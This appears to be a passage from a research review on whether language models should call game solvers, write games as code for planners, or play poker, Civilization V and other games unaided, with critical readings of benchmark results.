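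The main example is ToolPoker, a 7-billion-parameter language model that can call poker solvers. Lin, Dai and colleagues built it after finding that language models played poker badly on their own (*How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, 2026).

### How models alone went wrong

Lin and colleagues tested eight models from 2024 and 2025 on limit Texas hold'em and Leduc hold'em. Limit Texas hold'em has fixed bet sizes. Leduc hold'em is a six-card poker game in which each player gets one private card and one shared card appears halfway through the betting. The opponents were three programs trained by reinforcement learning (NFSP, DQN and DMC) and a version of CFR. In each match, the players played 50 deals and then replayed them with seats swapped, for 100 games in all.

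Every model lost to CFR in both games. Some did well against the other programs. GPT-4.1-mini, for example, won 60.5 chips from DQN in Leduc.

To find out why the models lost, the researchers had GPT-4.1-mini grade 20 samples of each model's written reasoning from 0 to 2 on three scales. These are some of the scores for Leduc:

| Model | Game theory rather than rules of thumb | Facts correct | Action fits the reasoning |
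|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.53 | 0.18 | 1.53 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.95 | 0.86 | 1.68 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.98 | 1.73 | 1.87 |
| o4-mini | 1.80 | 1.56 | 1.85 |

The transcripts illustrate the flaws. Qwen2.5-3B held the two of clubs and the ten of hearts, called the hand a "suited connector" (two neighbouring cards of the same suit), and raised. GPT-4o held a king and a ten, which win about 60% of the time against one opponent. It judged the hand too weak to play profitably, wrote that the optimal decision was to call, and then folded.

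Lin and colleagues call this last kind of error a "knowing–doing gap". It is the mildest of the three flaws in the table, since even the smallest model scored 1.53 out of 2. Scores for relying on rules of thumb and getting facts wrong differ much more between models. All these scores are rough because GPT-4.1-mini graded every model's reasoning, including its own. The perfect "professional" score that the paper uses as a reference comes from 20 samples curated with GPT-5, not from the reasoning of professional players.

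### Why training on solver answers fell short

Before giving a model any tools, Lin and colleagues tried to train the flaws away. They had Qwen2.5-7B imitate about 5,000 decisions by a CFR solver, each accompanied by an explanation that GPT-5-mini wrote in a professional's style. They then used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model toward whatever earns it a reward. Winning or losing a hand reveals little about which action was responsible, so they scored every action separately, using the solver's regrets:

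$$R(a)=\frac{r(a)-\bar r}{s}$$

Here r(a) is the solver's accumulated regret for not taking action a, and r̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the regrets across the available actions. If the regrets for raising, calling and folding are 4, 1 and −2, the rewards are about 1.2, 0 and −1.2, and the model learns to raise more. One weakness is that always taking the top-scoring action maximizes this reward, whereas an equilibrium strategy often has to mix actions.

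The training worked fairly well in Kuhn poker, where the model lost 2 chips to CFR over 100 games, compared with 36 before training. In Leduc it still lost 34, down from 68.5. Its reasoning now looked expert, and its score for game-theoretic thinking rose from 0.95 to 1.93, above o4-mini's, but its score for facts rose only from 0.86 to 1.06. The model had learned to imitate a solver's conclusions without any way to compute them. In one Leduc hand, it declared that the equilibrium "prescribes calling here with probability 1.0" and cited regret tables in support, although the only legal moves were to fold, check or raise.

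Lin and colleagues conclude that language models have a fundamental limitation here, but one small model, 5,000 examples and practice games against an opponent that moved at random are weak evidence for so broad a claim. *GENSTRAT* (2026) tested ten newer models in 27 small games against the exact equilibrium. None beat it, but one played about as well, as far as the researchers could measure. Full-sized poker remained harder. On the GTO Wizard Benchmark, GPT-5.3 lost about 16 big blinds per 100 hands to a near-equilibrium strategy. Lin and colleagues' conclusion is therefore out of date for small games, but using a solver is still reasonable when the calculation is large.

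### One call to the solver

ToolPoker also starts from Qwen2.5-7B. At each decision, the model reads a description of the hand and begins to reason in writing. It then writes a call to the solver, listing its own cards, the shared cards, the chips each side has bet, the number of raises and the legal actions. Software runs the call and inserts the results into the text. The model then continues its reasoning and names an action.

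A single call returns:

- the action the solver recommends, with the probabilities in its strategy;
- the hand's *equity*, which is roughly its chance of winning against the hands the opponent might hold;
- both players' *ranges*, meaning the hands each might hold and how likely each one is.

These figures come from several programs, including a CFR solver and an equity calculator. Lin and colleagues put these programs behind one interface because a model that calls them one at a time can carry an error from one call into the next. For comparison, they adapted ReTool, an existing training method, so that the same model called the poker tools separately. In Leduc, ReTool gained an average of 0.5 chips per 100 games and ToolPoker gained 6.8. The difference is in the expected direction, but it is too small over 100 games to be strong evidence.

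The model learns to make the call in two stages. It first imitates the 5,000 earlier explanations, into which a script has inserted solver calls and their results. Reinforcement learning follows, with the reward

$$R = R_{\text{answer}} + \alpha_f R_{\text{format}} + \alpha_t R_{\text{tool}}$$

R<sub>answer</sub> is 1 if the final action matches the solver's and −1 if it doesn't. R<sub>format</sub> is 1 if the reasoning, call, result and answer appear in the right order, and 0 otherwise. R<sub>tool</sub> is the fraction of calls that run successfully. The two α's are weights. Training ignores the text the solver produced, so that the model learns to use the results rather than predict them.

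### Results with and without the tool

The table shows net chips won over 100 games. The columns for learned opponents average the results against NFSP, DQN and DMC.

| Player | Leduc, learned opponents | Leduc, CFR | Limit hold'em, learned opponents | Limit hold'em, CFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | −74.5 | −68.5 | −128.5 | −101.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained without the tool | −48.3 | −34.0 | −80.2 | −70.2 |
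| o4-mini | −0.8 | −8.0 | −17.3 | −117.0 |
| ToolPoker | +10.2 | −3.0 | +61.7 | −5.0 |

ToolPoker improved on both other versions of Qwen2.5-7B against all eight opponents, and by wide margins in limit hold'em, so the gain is almost certainly real. It is much less certain how close ToolPoker came to CFR. Its loss in limit hold'em was 5 chips (2.5 big blinds per 100 hands), but a hundred hands are far too few to measure so small a gap. If a player typically won or lost 5 chips per hand, luck alone would often shift the total by about 50. Playing every deal from both seats removes only some of this luck.

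The comparison also does not isolate the effect of the tool, because ToolPoker's reinforcement learning used 400,000 game situations labelled with the solver's action, while the version without the tool used 5,000 solver examples. Access to the solver was not enough, since the model also had to learn to act on the solver's answers. When Lin and colleagues removed the reward for matching the solver's action, the model could still call the solver but lost 54.5 chips to CFR in Leduc and 72 to DMC, about as bad as with no training.

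In ToolPoker's remaining errors, the model either described the hand to the solver incorrectly or received the right answer and did something else. The paper's example of training data has a problem of each kind. The reasoning puts each player's bets at 10 chips, but the call to the solver gives 6. The final answer is to call, which is not among the legal actions (raise, fold or check). This may only be a slip in preparing the paper, but a model that imitated such examples would learn the mistakes that Lin and colleagues found.

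### What is left for the language model

In both poker games, a short script could send the state of the hand to the solver and play the move it returned. The script would not misstate the cards or ignore the solver's answer, so it would probably play slightly better than ToolPoker. Any argument for keeping a language model in charge therefore needs a reason other than the moves it chooses.

One candidate is explanation. ToolPoker's reasoning scored 1.95 out of 2 for factual accuracy in Leduc, but the judge checked it against the same kind of figures the solver had just supplied, so ToolPoker could score highly by repeating them correctly. The score doesn't show whether anyone could learn from the explanation. Wang, Beardsell and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies*, using other language models as the readers. They asked eight configurations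 of recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1, to predict how often a commercial solver would take each action with a given no-limit hold'em hand.

When the models were given only the cards and the betting, their predictions were off by an average of 21 percentage points per action. Adding numerical summaries from the solver, such as the hand's expected value, raised the error to 26 points. The error fell to 10 points when the models instead received a short rule contrasting the hand with another that the solver plays differently in the same situation. In one example, a player holds a ten and a nine, the shared cards are an eight, a six and a five, and the opponent has just raised. Models tended to fold this hand, which the solver never folds. The solver does fold a jack and a four, even though that hand needs the same card, a seven, to make a straight. After GPT-5.5 was shown this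 comparison, it moved closer to the solver's mix of calling and raising.

This is good evidence that solver output can be turned into a useful explanation, and that pasting in the numbers works poorly. It is weaker evidence that the language model is a good explainer, because the contrasts came from a small decision tree that Wang and colleagues had fitted to more than 250 million solver decisions, and the method used the solver's results for the hand being explained to pick the comparison.

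A general model could also add judgement about when to call the solver. ToolPoker doesn't test this, since its format reward requires a call at every decision. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) comes closer to testing it, using a simpler tool, a random number generator. Six models played a game in which one player, Row, tries to match the opponent's choice and the opponent tries to avoid a match. Raising Row's prize for matching on one option makes that option tempting, but in equilibrium Row must still choose each option half the time, because otherwise the opponent could predict the choice.

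Without the generator, the models took the tempting option at least 95% of the time when its prize was largest. Many had worked out the correct mix first. In one reply, Google's Gemma 4 wrote that in equilibrium it would flip a coin, continued "But since I have to pick one", and chose the larger prize.

Gemma 4 used the generator in 98% of decisions when the prizes were balanced but only 7% when they were not, which is when the generator mattered. Four of the six models remained predictable enough for an opponent to earn about 4 to 14% more than in equilibrium. The other two, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, used the generator in most of their decisions and had no detectable weakness. When Foster told the models what probabilities to use in a separate task, all six drew random numbers almost every time and came within about 3 percentage points of the target on average.

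These were late-2026 models, though not the largest of their families, so the problem is not limited to the older systems in the ToolPoker experiments. It matters for solver use because solvers often recommend mixed strategies. A model that receives "bet 60%, check 40%" and always bets discards much of what the solver computed. Designers can avoid this by having the solver also draw the action, but then the model has even less to decide.

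Knowing when to ignore the solver might be even more valuable. An equilibrium strategy protects a player but is not designed to exploit a weak opponent. In Leduc, GPT-4.1-mini playing alone won 41.5 chips from NFSP and 60.5 from DQN, while ToolPoker won 11.5 and 18. The samples are small, and GPT-4.1-mini lost more chips than ToolPoker to the two stronger opponents, but the pattern is what one would expect if the model was exploiting mistakes that the solver did not.

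Game-theoretic assumptions can fail more seriously outside poker. *Game-Theoretic Solvers with Bayesian Opponent Modeling and Moral Rhetoric Framing for GLEE* (2026) describes an agent for a competition in bargaining, negotiation and persuasion, which used solvers to set the numbers and a language model to write the messages. The paper reports that the solvers were fairly easy to build, and that the main difficulty was adapting them to opponents who did not behave as the theory assumed. A general model might notice this and adjust, but ToolPoker's training discourages it from doing so, because any departure from the solver's action reduces its reward.

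The same model might also be extended to other games. Lin and colleagues describe how they would adapt ToolPoker to Mahjong, but they did not build or test that version. Adapting it would require finding or writing a Mahjong solver, deciding how to express the game state in text, preparing new worked examples and repeating both stages of training. *PokerSkill* (2026), which describes a poker agent that uses no solver, lists dependence on solver access as a limitation of ToolPoker.

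Lin and colleagues did test an extension to three-player Leduc, where ToolPoker won 30.8 chips, GPT-4.1-mini won 5.9 and the untrained Qwen2.5-7B lost 36.7. Three-player Leduc is still poker, so the result doesn't support their claim that the method generalises beyond poker. It shows that the method can work again after retraining on a closely related game, but not that a general model can pick up an unfamiliar solver and use it well, which the calculator comparison implies.

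### Delegation where no equilibrium solver exists

Most strategic problems, including the computer game *Civilization V*, have no solver to call. Players in *Civilization V* build empires over hundreds of turns. Midway through, a player may have ten cities and fifty units, can see only part of the map, and can win by conquest, culture, diplomacy or science. Alliances shift, so it is a mixed-motive game. Earlier agents that relied entirely on a language model or on reinforcement learning struggled to survive a full game of this type.

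*Vox Deorum* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) has a language model set strategy and the game's own AI carry it out. Once per turn, the model reads a summary of the game and chooses the type of victory to aim for, the economic and military priorities, the next technology and policy, and how friendly or deceitful to be toward other players. The game's AI, in a version improved by volunteers, then moves the units, picks targets and runs the cities. Most of the model's choices change the weights in the AI's search. For example, selecting the "LosingMoney" strategy makes the AI less likely to expand the army and more likely to construct buildings that earn money.

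This reverses the roles in ToolPoker, where the solver works out what to do and the language model reports it. Here the language model sets the goals and a conventional program works out how to pursue them, but no part of the system can check whether the goals are good.

Chen and colleagues ran 2,327 complete four-player games on a small map. The built-in AI controlled three players in every game. It also controlled the fourth in 919 games, while OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B set that player's strategy in 983 and Z.ai's GLM-4.6 did so in 425. After adjusting for the player's civilization, GPT-OSS-120B's win rate was 2.7 percentage points lower than the built-in AI's, and GLM-4.6's was 1.6 points lower. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the data are also consistent with a true deficit of around six points, which would be substantial when equally strong players would each win about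 a quarter of the games.

The models did change how the games went. The share of wins that came by conquest was about 31 percentage points higher for GPT-OSS-120B than for the built-in AI. Both models also changed strategy less often. The built-in AI did so about 52 times per 100 turns, compared with 34 for GPT-OSS-120B and 14 for GLM-4.6. Sometimes this was because a model failed to adapt or judged its position too favorably, as when one chose the strategy "WinningWars" in a war it was losing and hastened its defeat.

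The tie in win rate is hard to interpret because the same program handled the units and cities in every game. The models may have been about as good at strategy as the module they replaced, or the choice of strategy may have so little effect on who wins that almost any sensible choices would have produced a tie. Games with randomly chosen strategies would help to distinguish these explanations, but Chen and colleagues compared the models only with the standard AI.

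Chen and colleagues also gave the models only a simple prompt and almost no memory beyond their last decision. The models could make the player more or less warlike but could not declare war or propose a treaty, so a war might begin before the model had prepared for it. Larger models with better memory could well do more with the same design. But the opponent was a commercial game's AI, and such AIs often need large bonuses to challenge good human players, so even a clear win would not have shown superhuman strategy.

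## The view that a general model should write the game as code for a planner to search

ToolPoker could call a poker solver only because people had already written one. A language model can avoid this dependence by writing the game itself as code. A planner such as MCTS can then search any game for which the code returns the legal moves, the result of each move and the final payoffs. A language model could write this code, called a code world model, from a rulebook for any game whose rules someone can describe.

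*Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues, 2025) provides the main evidence for this view. The Google DeepMind team had Gemini 2.5 Pro write programs for ten games, four of them newly invented, and passed the programs to standard planners. They report that the resulting players matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing its own moves in nine of the ten games, although many of the wins came from illegal moves by Gemini.

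The argument for this approach is that the language model has to interpret the rules only once, before play starts. After that, extra computing time goes into search, which improves the moves as long as the program is correct. People can also read and test a program, which they can't do with a model's unexplained choice of move. Code is also compact, because a program states each rule once, however often it applies. By contrast, Lehrach and colleagues note that an earlier system, in which a language model wrote out the whole game tree, handled at most 25 decision points, about the size of Kuhn poker.

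Code world models began with simpler environments, which had no opponents and no hidden information. WorldCoder and GIF-MCTS, the method in *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (2024), used language models to write and repair programs that modeled these environments.

### From a rulebook to a working program

Gemini receives the rules in plain English and the records of five complete games between players who moved at random. It then writes a set of Python functions in the format of OpenSpiel, an open library of games for AI research. For the version of rock-paper-scissors in which the first player's choice lies face down, a program of this kind could be as short as this:

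```python
BEATS = {"rock": "scissors", "paper": "rock", "scissors": "paper"}

def get_current_player(state):        # state lists the choices so far
    return len(state) if len(state) < 2 else -4    # -4: game over

def get_legal_actions(state):
    return list(BEATS) if len(state) < 2 else []

def apply_action(state, action):
    return state + [action]

def get_observations(state):          # what each player can see
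    return [state, ["face down"] if len(state) == 1 else state]

def get_rewards(state):
    if len(state) < 2 or state[0] == state[1]:
        return [0, 0]
    return [1, -1] if BEATS[state[0]] == state[1] else [-1, 1]
```

The planner needs no knowledge of the game beyond what the program provides. It gets the legal actions, applies one, and repeats until the game ends and the program returns the rewards.

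For every move in the five recorded games, software generates *unit tests*, which run a function and compare its output with the record. In the toy game, one test might start from "rock", apply "paper", and check that the rewards are −1 and 1. The tests cover the next state, each player's view, the legal moves and the rewards, and they also catch crashes. Lehrach and colleagues define a program's *transition accuracy* as the share of these tests it passes.

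The first draft often fails some tests. Gemini can repair it in one long conversation, receiving each error message and trying again. The team mostly used a tree search over candidate programs, which worked slightly better. The search keeps every version, picks one, and sends it to Gemini in a fresh prompt with a failed test and the error message. The revised program becomes a new branch. To pick a version, the search uses *Thompson sampling*, a randomised rule that favors programs that pass many tests or have had few repairs, a trade-off like the one MCTS makes among moves. If a repair makes the program worse, the search can return to an earlier version. The search stops when every test passes or after 500 attempts.

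In the five games without hidden information, Gemini always eventually wrote a program that passed every test. It needed an average of 2 calls for tic-tac-toe and Connect Four, 5.2 for an invented form of chess on a 5 × 5 board, and 16.8 for backgammon. The team then checked the programs on 10,000 moves from new games. Accuracy was 99.93% in backgammon and 100% in the other four. Two of those four were invented, so Gemini can't simply have copied existing code for them, although both are variations on well-known games.

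Gemini also wrote *value functions*, which estimate how good an unfinished position is. Without one, the planner scores a new position by playing it out ten times with random moves. The recorded games contain no correct values to test against, so the team generated several functions and ran a tournament between them inside the code world model. The winner helped in only two games, one of which was bargaining, where players divide a pool of items. When a player has an offer to consider, one of these functions returns the higher of the offer's value and half the pool's value.

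### Guessing what is hidden

A planner for an imperfect-information game has to keep dealing out the hidden cards in ways that fit what it has observed. Nobody has written the code to do this for a new game, so Gemini writes that too, as an *inference function*. The function takes one player's observations and actions and returns a full history that could have produced them, including the other player's moves and any chance events. For the second player in the toy game, it only has to guess the face-down choice:

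```python
def resample_history(obs_action_history, player_id):
    return [random.choice(list(BEATS))] if player_id == 1 else []
```

To test such a function, software runs the guessed history through the code world model and checks that it reproduces exactly what the player saw and did. This catches many impossible guesses, such as one that gives the opponent a card the player holds, but it doesn't check whether the guesses appear with the right frequencies. For example, the toy function guesses each shape a third of the time, and it passes even when the opponent nearly always picks rock.

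The published program for bargaining has an error in its inference function. In this game, each player values the items differently and can't see the other's values. In nearly all the deals that the program lists, the whole pool is worth 10 points to each player. The inference function doesn't apply this constraint and draws each of the opponent's values at random from 0 to 10, so most of the opponents it generates could not occur in the game. The tests miss the error because they compare only what the player saw.

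For these programs, the five recorded games included the information hidden from the players during play. Lehrach and colleagues call this *open deck*. It suits a designer developing a new game, or friends teaching a game with the cards face up. In the harder *closed deck* case, the records contain only what one player saw and nobody ever reveals the hidden cards, so most of the transition tests are impossible to write.

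The team treats the two pieces of code as an *autoencoder*, a system that converts its input into a hidden form and then reconstructs it. The inference function turns a player's observations into a guessed history, and the code world model turns that history back into observations. The test passes if the two sets of observations match. An ordinary autoencoder has to learn something useful because its hidden form is too small to hold a copy of the input. Here, the written rules and the required functions are meant to rule out trivial solutions. A further test plays random moves to check that the game ends without crashing.

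A match also says something about probability. If o is everything the player saw, h ranges over the histories possible under program M, and h̃ is a guessed history that reproduces o, then

$$p_M(o)=\sum_h p_M(o\mid h)\,p_M(h)\ \ge\ p_M(\tilde h)$$

The program therefore makes the player's observations at least as likely as the guessed history. A program that can explain the observations only through very unlikely histories gets a low bound. However, the repair process checks only whether the observations match and whether the code runs, and doesn't use this bound.

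That leaves room for shortcuts. For example, the published closed-deck program for bargaining always sets the opponent's values for the three items to 3, 3 and 4, so the planner treats the opponent's preferences as known. On new games, the closed-deck inference functions for bargaining passed 67% of their tests, compared with 100% for the open-deck ones. In Leduc poker, the closed-deck functions passed 97%.

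### Results in the ten games

The planners ran 1,000 simulations before every move, using MCTS or, when information was hidden, information-set MCTS. Their opponents were Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing its own moves, a planner given the true rules, and a player that moved at random. Gemini had the same rules and five recorded games. The table covers the seven games that end in a win, loss or draw, with 100 matches from each seat. Results for games with hidden information are for the open-deck programs.

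| Game | Against Gemini (won–lost–drawn) | Wins by forfeit | Against planner with true rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 5–0–195 | 0 | 0–0–200 |
| Connect Four | 200–0–0 | 3 | 97–103–0 |
| Backgammon | 200–0–0 | 200 | 15–185–0 |
| Generalized tic-tac-toe (new) | 182–17–1 | 0 | 125–75–0 |
| Generalized chess (new) | 200–0–0 | 189 | 67–60–73 |
| Quadranto (new) | 166–26–8 | 16 | 17–10–173 |
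| Hand of War (new) | 68–118–14 | 16 | 51–133–16 |

The software that ran the games did not tell players which moves were legal, and a player that attempted an illegal move forfeited. Every win over Gemini in backgammon, and almost every win in generalized chess, came from such a forfeit. Those games show that a code world model helps a player avoid illegal moves, but they are no evidence that Gemini planned badly. Giving Gemini a list of the legal moves would have made the comparison better.

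The results in Connect Four, generalized tic-tac-toe (four in a row on a 6 × 6 grid) and Quadranto are more convincing. In Quadranto, two players hunt each other on a 4 × 4 grid, and each knows only which quarter of the grid the other is in. Gemini made mostly legal moves in these games and still lost heavily. But it is a 2025 model, and current models might do much better.

The comparison with the true rules tests the programs themselves. A correct program should do about as well as the original, and in Connect Four it did. In generalized tic-tac-toe it did better, probably because it had a value function and its opponent did not. Among the games without hidden information, the code world model did badly only in backgammon, where the detailed results show it losing 92% of its games from one seat and 93% from the other. Lehrach and colleagues don't explain these losses, which contradict their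 statement that neither planner clearly won any of these games. Passing nearly every test evidently doesn't guarantee good play, a problem that *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) examines.

The other three games have numerical payoffs. In bargaining, the planner with the code world model earned an average of 8.9 points to Gemini's 4.0. In Leduc poker it averaged 0.8 chips a game ahead of Gemini and 0.2 behind the planner with the true rules, but results varied so much from hand to hand that neither gap is good evidence of a difference in skill.

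The third was gin rummy, where the method failed. Players draw and discard cards to build sets and runs, and either may end the round by "knocking". The knocker then lays down each set or run in turn, the opponent adds cards to them, and the score depends on the cards each side has left. After 500 attempts, the programs passed an average of 78% of their tests and 75% of the tests on new games, according to the paper's table, though its text gives 84% and 79%. Lehrach and colleagues blame the long scoring procedure, which is hard to reconstruct from five examples.

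The code world model's player nonetheless "beat" Gemini at gin rummy by about 122 points a game, because Gemini forfeited 199 of the 200 games. Against the planner with the true rules, the code world model's player forfeited 94% of games. It also lost slightly to the random player. In all these matches, the average payoffs equal 123 points multiplied by the difference between the two sides' forfeit rates. Games that ended without a forfeit therefore seem to have contributed nothing to the averages, and gin rummy should not count as a success for the method.

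Hand of War, a 16-card game in which the higher card wins each battle, is the only game where Lehrach and colleagues concede that their method lost to Gemini. The open-deck programs were about 98% accurate on new games, yet the planner using them won only 66 games against the random player and lost 119. The closed-deck programs did better, beating the random player 123–50 and Gemini 95–67. Lehrach and colleagues suggest that Gemini wrote simpler programs when it didn't have to match recorded hidden states. Luck could also explain the difference, since they repeated the writing process only five times. In most of the other games, the closed-deck programs played somewhat worse than the open-deck ones but about as well as Gemini or better.

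A code world model can also be used to train neural networks to play the game. Lehrach and colleagues used PPO, a common reinforcement learning method, to train small networks inside the generated programs for 10 million steps. Playing without search, the networks generally did as well as Gemini or better, but they nearly always lost to the planner in the games without hidden information. They had trained only against an opponent that moved at random, so longer training against stronger opponents might narrow the gap.

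### How far a standard planner can go

Even with a perfect code world model, the quality of play depends on the planner. Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, measured the exploitability of planners given the true rules of three small games. In the table, the standard planner is a form of information-set MCTS with 1,000 simulations per move. Lower figures are better.

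| Player | Kuhn poker | Leduc poker | Liar's dice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 0.458 | 2.374 | 0.781 |
| Standard planner | 0.170 | 1.517 | 0.570 |
| CFR, 100 iterations | 0.008 | 0.096 | 0.022 |

Search methods designed by a language model reduced the planner's figure in Leduc to about 0.9, still more than nine times CFR's. Li and colleagues attribute the gap partly to strategy fusion and non-locality, the faults that Cowling and colleagues described, and add that with more simulations the planner tends to settle on a single move, which makes it predictable.

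This counts against the choice of planner rather than against writing games as code. CFR needs much the same functions as MCTS, so a CFR solver could instead use a program that describes Leduc correctly. Lehrach and colleagues did not try this. It would be easy in Leduc, which has 936 information sets, but much harder in a game too large for CFR to handle without abstraction.

Games without hidden information have a different limit. Li and colleagues tested their planners, which used evaluation rules also written by a language model, against specialised game engines. The engines won nearly every game at medium and high settings. Against the engines' lowest settings, the planners scored 32–41% in Othello, at most 10% in Go on a small board and at most 7% in chess. Li and colleagues conclude that search can improve on a player's existing knowledge of positions but can't replace missing knowledge.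 AlphaZero acquired that knowledge by playing itself, starting from correct rules. A code world model could in principle supply the rules for the same kind of training, which would be a more plausible route to superhuman play than 1,000 simulations with random playouts. The PPO experiment is a small step in that direction.

The code-writing itself has scaled up well since 2025. Li and colleagues had language models turn Wikipedia rule descriptions for 360 games, 166 of them with hidden information, into C++ programs, with up to 100 attempts to fix code that would not compile. To check the process, the team also generated programs for 38 games that already had human-written versions and compared the two over 10,000 simulated games each. The legal moves always matched. This result is a large advance on the gin rummy result, though it probably overstates how well the process works in general.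 The team excluded articles with unclear rules, and the 38 games include chess, backgammon and others whose code is easy to find online. The other 360 programs had no human-written version to compare against.

### Teaching the skill to a small model

Lehrach and colleagues needed a leading model and, for the harder games, hundreds of calls to it. In *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models*, Serapio, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tried to train Qwen2.5-3B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, to write a usable program in one attempt.

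They assembled 30 games and had Gemini 3 Pro write and repair a reference program for each. The small model first learned to imitate the programs for 23 of the games. It then practised by reinforcement learning, with a reward based on four groups of tests:

- whether the code compiles and contains the required functions (15% of the reward);
- whether it survives random play without crashing or breaking basic rules, such as offering moves after the game has ended (25%);
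- whether it gives the right results in about five short scenarios that a leading model derived from the rules (30%);
- in games with hidden information, whether guessed histories reproduce what the player saw (30%).

A program had to do reasonably well on the first two groups before the others counted. These tests need no recordings from an existing version of the game, so they work for new games. But the model that wrote the scenarios may have misunderstood the rules.

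On the seven games held back for testing, training raised the small model's average score from 47.3% to 53.2%. GPT-4o, a much larger model from 2024, scored 66.7%. These averages make all the models look better than they are, because most of the credit was given just for code that ran. In the scenarios that tested the rules, the small model improved from 8.5% to 14.4%, and GPT-4o scored 33.8%. For hidden histories, the small model improved from 3.3% to 5.3%, and GPT-4o scored 14.0%. In gin rummy, neither the fully trained small model nor GPT-4o passed a single scenario.

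Training sometimes made the programs worse. After the imitation stage, the small model's gin rummy programs had more syntax errors, apparently because it was forcing the game into patterns copied from its training examples. In several other programs, it wrote a placeholder with a comment that guessing the hidden history was too difficult.

So the training taught the small model the form of a code world model much better than the content. Serapio and colleagues did not connect any of the programs to a planner, and at these scores few of the programs would have described their games correctly. The model also had only one attempt at each program. Much of the method's success with Gemini came from test results and repeated repair, which might help a small model too.

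### Whether a strong model needs to write the game down

A capable model might understand a game well enough without writing it as a formal program. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, tested this on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of single-player puzzle games whose rules the player must work out by trying things. All versions of the agent could write and run Python. One had to keep only written notes about how the game worked. Another had to maintain a program that simulated the game. A third also had to simplify its program regularly and check that it reproduced every observation so far. The scores reflect how many levels the agent completed and how few actions it needed compared with people.

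| Model and reasoning effort | Notes | Program | Program, simplified and checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 74.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 92.3 | – | 99.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 96.0 | – | 98.8 |

Requiring the model to maintain a program helped in only one of the four settings where Rodionov tested that requirement alone. Simplifying and checking the program gave the best score every time, but used roughly two to three times as many computing resources as keeping notes. A better model or more reasoning usually mattered more than the choice of method. At maximum effort, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all 183 levels with notes alone, although these public games may have been in its training data.

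The experiment supports Lehrach and colleagues' emphasis on testing programs against recorded play, but it casts doubt on the assumption that a strong model always needs such a program. It is less directly relevant to games with opponents. An agent that has worked out the rules of a single-player puzzle can often carry out a plan, but in Connect Four it also has to consider every good reply. A planner with a correct program can check those replies thousands of times before each move.

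## The view that general models will learn to plan without a separate solver

GPT-5.6 Sol completed every level of the public ARC-AGI-3 puzzles with written notes alone. Some researchers expect that general models will soon also plan well enough in games with opponents to do without a separate planner. *PokerSkill* concludes that as general models improve, poker agents built on them may get stronger "without any additional engineering".

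This view is appealing because a person or a model has to specify the game before a solver or planner can be used. For the view to be right, a general model has to play well enough that building or calling a solver isn't worth the trouble, but it doesn't have to beat the best solver at poker. If the goal is superhuman play, however, the model has to play better than the best people, and few of the tests so far compare models with people.

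The best evidence for this view comes from poker. In *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026), language models played two-player no-limit Texas hold'em against a program that plays close to equilibrium. GPT-4 lost 136.2 big blinds per hundred hands, while GPT-5.3, released two years and nine months later, lost 16.

### How the poker benchmark works

GTO Wizard AI is a poker program from GTO Wizard, a company that sells tools for studying the game. "GTO" stands for "game-theory optimal", the players' term for equilibrium play. The program combines equilibrium-finding algorithms with neural networks trained on hundreds of millions of hands of self-play, and it computes its strategy during the hand. In 2022 it beat Slumbot, the winner of the last Annual Computer Poker Competition, by 19.4 big blinds per 100 hands over 150,000 hands.

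Each language model played 5,000 hands. Both players started every hand with 200 big blinds. The model received its cards, the shared cards and the betting so far as text, and replied with an action and a sentence or two of explanation. It had no calculator or other tools, and no training for the task.

Five thousand hands of poker would normally be too few to separate good players from lucky ones. Provost and colleagues therefore used AIVAT, a method that removes much of the luck from a result without favoring either side. The scores for GPT-5.4 show how much difference this makes. It finished the match 29.1 bb/100 *ahead*, a profit of about 1,450 big blinds. AIVAT then made three changes:

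- It replaced the actual result with an average over all the hands the solver could have held and played the same way, which cut the profit to 5.5.
- It subtracted 9.6 for the good cards GPT-5.4 had received.
- It subtracted 13.8 because the solver, which randomizes, had happened to choose actions that suited GPT-5.4.

That leaves the loss of 17.8 big blinds per 100 hands that Provost and colleagues report. AIVAT cuts the standard deviation to about a third, so 5,000 hands give about as precise an estimate as roughly 50,000 would without it.

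These are some of the results. The rows for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 come from *PokerSkill*, which tested both models against the same opponent in April and May 2026.

| Player | Luck-adjusted result (bb/100) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | −136.2 | 13.1 |
| Folding every hand | −64.6 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4o | −60.9 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | −57.5 | 6.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −39.2 | 4.9 |
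| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.8 | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 | 4.4 |
| GPT-5.4, extra-high reasoning | −17.8 | 3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −17.0 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.3, extra-high reasoning | −16.0 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.5, extra-high reasoning | −13.2 | 2.5 |

All of these models are older than GPT-6 and Gemini 4, which may well play better.

The company that owns the solver also designed the test, and it has a commercial interest in language models looking weak beside its product. Outsiders cannot inspect the program to check how close it is to equilibrium, but anyone can apply to play against it. The university-based *PokerSkill* team did so and got results in line with the company's own, although the company's server dealt the cards and calculated the scores.

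GTO Wizard's *AI Poker Leaderboard*, an undated web page, advertises that no major language model has won. This standard is misleading because an equilibrium strategy does not lose on average in this game, so a perfect player would only break even against it.

### What a loss of 13 to 16 big blinds means

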